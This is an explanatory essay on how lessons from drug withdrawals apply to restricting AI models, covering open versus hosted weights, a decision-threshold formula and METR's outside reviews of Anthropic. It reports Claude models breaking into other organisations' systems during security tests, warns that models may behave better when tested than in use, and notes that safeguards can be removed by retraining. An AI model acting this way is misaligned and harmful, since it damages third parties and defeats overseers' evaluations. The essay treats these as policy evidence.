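NTIA wrote its plan under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The plan was only advice, and Congress never made it law. American policy has since centred on voluntary testing before release, which an executive order set up in June 2026.

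On 4 August, officials discussed the details of the framework with AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that developers of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would submit them for testing, but American open-weight models would be exempt. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said that the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models after all. As Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, the government still had not published the framework in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

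Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Industry executives said skipping the tests would be risky, and OpenAI delayed its newest tools while officials finished the framework. But the arrangement gives officials influence without a clear legal power to order a model off the market. Export controls have legal force, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

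The European Commission has clearer powers. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. It can also demand measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". That is close to the European standard for withdrawing a medicine, which is solid evidence that raises reasonable doubts. But if the model's weights are public, the provider can stop distributing them but can't stop others from doing so.

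### How models differ from drugs

The developer of a hosted model, which people use over the internet, can keep far more detailed records than any health insurer. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other internal work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). No drug regulator could re-examine every patient in this way. However, searching customers' conversations would raise privacy problems that searching these internal records did not. The developer of an open-weight model also has no record of what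 people do with it on their own computers.

**Changing versions.** A rofecoxib tablet was the same drug in 2004 as in 1999, so researchers could pool five years of data. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that regulators can combine data only if the products are similar enough. A developer or user can change an AI model's risks by training it further or connecting it to new software. If a model handles a million conversations without a certain failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million, but that limit no longer strictly applies after an update.

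If someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, thousands of people can misuse the model the next day, so a low rate of harm in the past is weak evidence about the future. By contrast, one patient's heart attack does not make another patient's more likely. Drug assessors also know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have long experience measuring them. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests of AI models to the stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that training may produce models that behave better in tests than in use.

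**Comparison groups.** Comparisons are easier for hosted models, because a developer can randomly give some users a new safeguard and compare them with the rest. For open weights, NTIA wanted officials to consider only the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond existing technology, including closed models. This is reasonable when deciding about a single model, but the choice of comparison matters as much as it did when rofecoxib was compared with naproxen. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk could increase greatly without any single comparison showing it.

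**Recall.** When a company withdraws a drug, patients soon run out of pills. A hosted model can disappear even faster. According to Ramkumar, two versions of Anthropic's Mythos had shut down by August 2026. If a model's weights are open, the developer can ask websites to remove the files, but people who have downloaded them can keep sharing them. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further and then distribute the altered copy. NTIA noted that takedown requests work better against large or heavily used models because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

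### Why waiting for evidence is worth less

The rule for restricting a drug compared acting now with never acting. It favoured restriction when p, the probability that the drug is harmful on balance, was above B/(B + H). B is the benefit people lose if a safe product is restricted, and H is the net harm an unsafe product does if it stays available. But a regulator can also leave the product available, collect evidence and act later. NTIA's plan relies on this option without calculating its value. The drug rule can be extended to calculate it.

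Let f be the fraction of the harm that acting later would prevent. Waiting then risks only (1 − f)H, so withholding the product is better when

p(1 − f)H > (1 − p)B

which rearranges to

p > B/(B + (1 − f)H)

If acting later prevents nothing, f is 0 and the formula reduces to the original rule. The closer f is to 1, the stronger the case for releasing the product and monitoring it. The formula assumes that monitoring always reveals a real harm eventually and never raises a false alarm.

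Suppose B is 1 and H is 4, as in the drug example. Suppose also that a dangerous model would do its harm evenly over five years and that convincing evidence would take one year to arrive. If the model is hosted, the developer can switch it off after that year and prevent 80% of the harm, so the threshold for withholding it is 1/1.8, or 56%. Suppose instead that the weights are public and takedowns prevent only an eighth of the harm remaining after the first year, or 10% of the total. The threshold then falls to 1/4.6, or 22%.

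These are the expected losses if the probability of harm is 30%:

| Decision | Expected harm | Expected benefit lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Host it, and switch it off if it proves harmful | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Publish the weights, and act if it proves harmful | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 |

On these figures, the developer should host the model but not publish its weights. The table leaves out two advantages of open weights, which are that users can adapt the model freely and keep their data private. If those advantages make up 40% of B, the loss from hosting rises by 0.28 to 0.52, which is still the lowest.

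A developer could also host the model for a year and then publish the weights if no harm appears. NTIA describes staged releases of this kind, which give researchers time to find problems before more people get access. With the same figures, the total loss from this approach is about 0.30. But some harms may appear only after users have removed the safeguards. If half the dangerous models show no harm during the hosted year for that reason, the loss rises to about 0.72, slightly more than the loss from withholding the model altogether.

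Withholding models also keeps safe ones from being used. In this example, 70% of the withheld models would have been safe, and nobody would ever find out which ones. After companies stopped selling Bendectin, researchers could still show from old records that it had been harmless, but a model that nobody has used leaves no such records.

Defenders of open release stress these lost benefits. NTIA lists several, including a wider range of people doing AI research and less control of the market by a few large companies. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

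They can also argue that a restriction achieves little if a similar model is already public. This reduces H in the formula. If the new model would add only 0.5 units of harm instead of 4, the threshold for withholding its weights rises from 22% to 69%. The argument is convincing for a model that only matches existing ones, but it does not apply to the first open model with a dangerous new ability. To tell these cases apart, officials would need to measure how far open models are behind closed ones, as NTIA recommended.

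### Approval before release

If acting after release achieves little, governments could require approval before release, as they do for drugs. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a regulator is potentially most powerful at this stage, because the company cannot sell the product until it complies. AI Now says the FDA's power drops significantly once a drug is on sale. The drop was larger when rofecoxib was on the market, because the FDA only gained the power to order studies and label changes in 2007.

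AI Now takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It thinks the FDA's methods are best suited to particular applications, where testers can check whether a product does its job safely. For a general-purpose model, nobody can list every possible harm in advance, so the rules that protect the financial system may be a better guide. AI Now also wants companies to show that their products work. Without such evidence, nobody can estimate B, so a regulator can't weigh benefits against risks.

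Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a government veto. They argue that it works for drugs partly because a drug company earns most from its newest products and needs the regulator's goodwill for the next one. The same could apply to AI companies, which release new models often.

But a regulator also has to know who is developing what. New drugs are hard to sell secretly because insurers and doctors have to deal with them, whereas a small laboratory might modify an AI model without anyone noticing. The companies that supply computing power could probably detect the largest training runs, though. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its requests after it approves a drug. Companies agreed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments. Carpenter and Ezell do not consider these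 obstacles permanent, and they recommend experimenting with different kinds of regulation.

Others reject licensing altogether. AI Now quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call it a recipe for technological stagnation. The drug cases give this some support, because American women had no approved drug for nausea in pregnancy for 30 years after Bendectin was withdrawn, even though the FDA had cleared it.

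### Where the lessons come from

Short of full approval, the drug cases suggest five ways to improve the monitoring and restriction of models. Some already appear in proposals for AI, and others are inferences from what happened with drugs:

| Lesson | Basis |
|---|---|
| Let outsiders examine developers' data | NTIA and AI Now want more disclosure; rofecoxib and rosiglitazone support it |
| Set thresholds for action in advance | NTIA recommends thresholds; adding a deadline for the decision is an inference from rosiglitazone |
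| Separate evaluators from those who approved the release | Inference from the FDA's internal disputes and the EU's drug-safety committee |
| Use graded restrictions | NTIA describes staged access before release; grading them afterwards is an inference from drug law |
| Set dates for reviewing restrictions | Inference from clozapine and rosiglitazone |

### Outside access and the METR reviews

Outsiders could have pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib years earlier if the company had published them all. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a recent test of outside access in AI. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave a rating of low to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

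Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They thought Anthropic's evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. Examples in an internal version of the report that were missing from the public one also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

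Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. A more serious limitation is that the reviewers relied entirely on the company's own report, so they could judge whether its argument made sense but could not check the facts behind it.

METR had much better access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews without taking payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This time METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

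Details missing from a public statement can change what readers conclude. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. This is a better reason for secrecy than Merck had, because a competitor could use Anthropic's research methods immediately, while patents protected rofecoxib regardless of what Merck published about its safety. A government regulator could see withheld evidence in confidence, as the FDA does, but access does not guarantee action. The FDA had the full heart-attack figures for rofecoxib about 18 months before the label changed.

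The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) states that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, has social ties to people at AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. The difference in staffing is large, since Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

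Even weak outside scrutiny can help, though. Anthropic found its fourth break-in, from January, only because it was collecting transcripts in August to share with METR. Its own search had missed those transcripts.

### Thresholds set in advance

Regulators postponed a harder decision on rosiglitazone until the RECORD trial ended, but the trial did not settle the question. If they had announced in 2007 what they would do after an unclear result, they would have found it harder to justify waiting another three years.

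A company commits itself to little if it sets a threshold, measures the result and can move the threshold. Anthropic sets thresholds for its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but said they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons for such changes. According to ai.rud.is, the company's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to be informative.

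Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a related complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic used to promise to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not show that its models were safe enough. It dropped that promise when it revised its policy. Amodei replied that the company needs flexibility.

The diabetes drug cases partly support Amodei, because the FDA's 2008 safety limit left out heart failure, rosiglitazone's clearest harm. Measurements can also be too imprecise to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of 2 would fall inside that interval, so the estimate would not show whether Anthropic had exceeded it.

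When a model has probably crossed a threshold, it would therefore be better to require a decision on whether to restrict it than to ban it automatically. The developer or regulator would have to decide by a fixed date and publish its reasons. Outsiders would have to approve any change to the threshold.

### Separating evaluators from those who approved the release

The FDA office that approves drugs and the office that monitors them disagreed over rosiglitazone. AI companies usually decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release, and later judge whether that decision was right. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of its risk assessment. This review may catch errors, but it is hardly independent, because the assessment is about Claude models.

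There is little evidence from drugs that separation leads to faster action. Separation also has a drawback, because the people who built a model understand it best. The EU has a compromise in which the bodies its drug-safety committee advises must explain any departure from the committee's recommendations. An AI company could give its safety evaluators the same right to an explanation without a new agency or law. But a company can withdraw a right it grants voluntarily, which is Gyges's objection to METR's access.

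### Graded restrictions and review dates

The developer of a hosted model has many options between doing nothing and switching it off. It can block certain requests, verify users' identities, limit dangerous features to approved organisations or stop the model from running unattended. As with drugs, a milder restriction needs less evidence. With open weights, a developer mostly has to choose before release, when it can give selected researchers access first. Licences can forbid harmful uses after release, but NTIA notes that they can be hard to enforce.

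A partial restriction is useful only if it works, and a failure can go unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers (programs that screen for misuse), and it later raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. As with a REMS, a low rate of harm does not show that a classifier works, but a developer could check by regularly sending test requests that the classifier should block.

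Restrictions can also last too long. The FDA kept its strict conditions on clozapine for almost ten years, although they sometimes prevented patients from getting the drug. Restrictions on AI may go out of date much sooner, for instance once an open model with the same abilities is available. A fixed review date would make officials re-examine the evidence, but companies would know when to lobby, and a restriction that expired automatically might end while the danger remained.

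The rule could therefore depend on whether a release can be undone. A restriction on a hosted model could expire unless the regulator renewed it, because the regulator could reimpose it if problems appeared. A restriction on publishing weights would continue until the regulator lifted it, because nobody could undo the release. The regulator would still need a deadline for that decision, or it could keep a safe model from the public indefinitely by not reviewing it.
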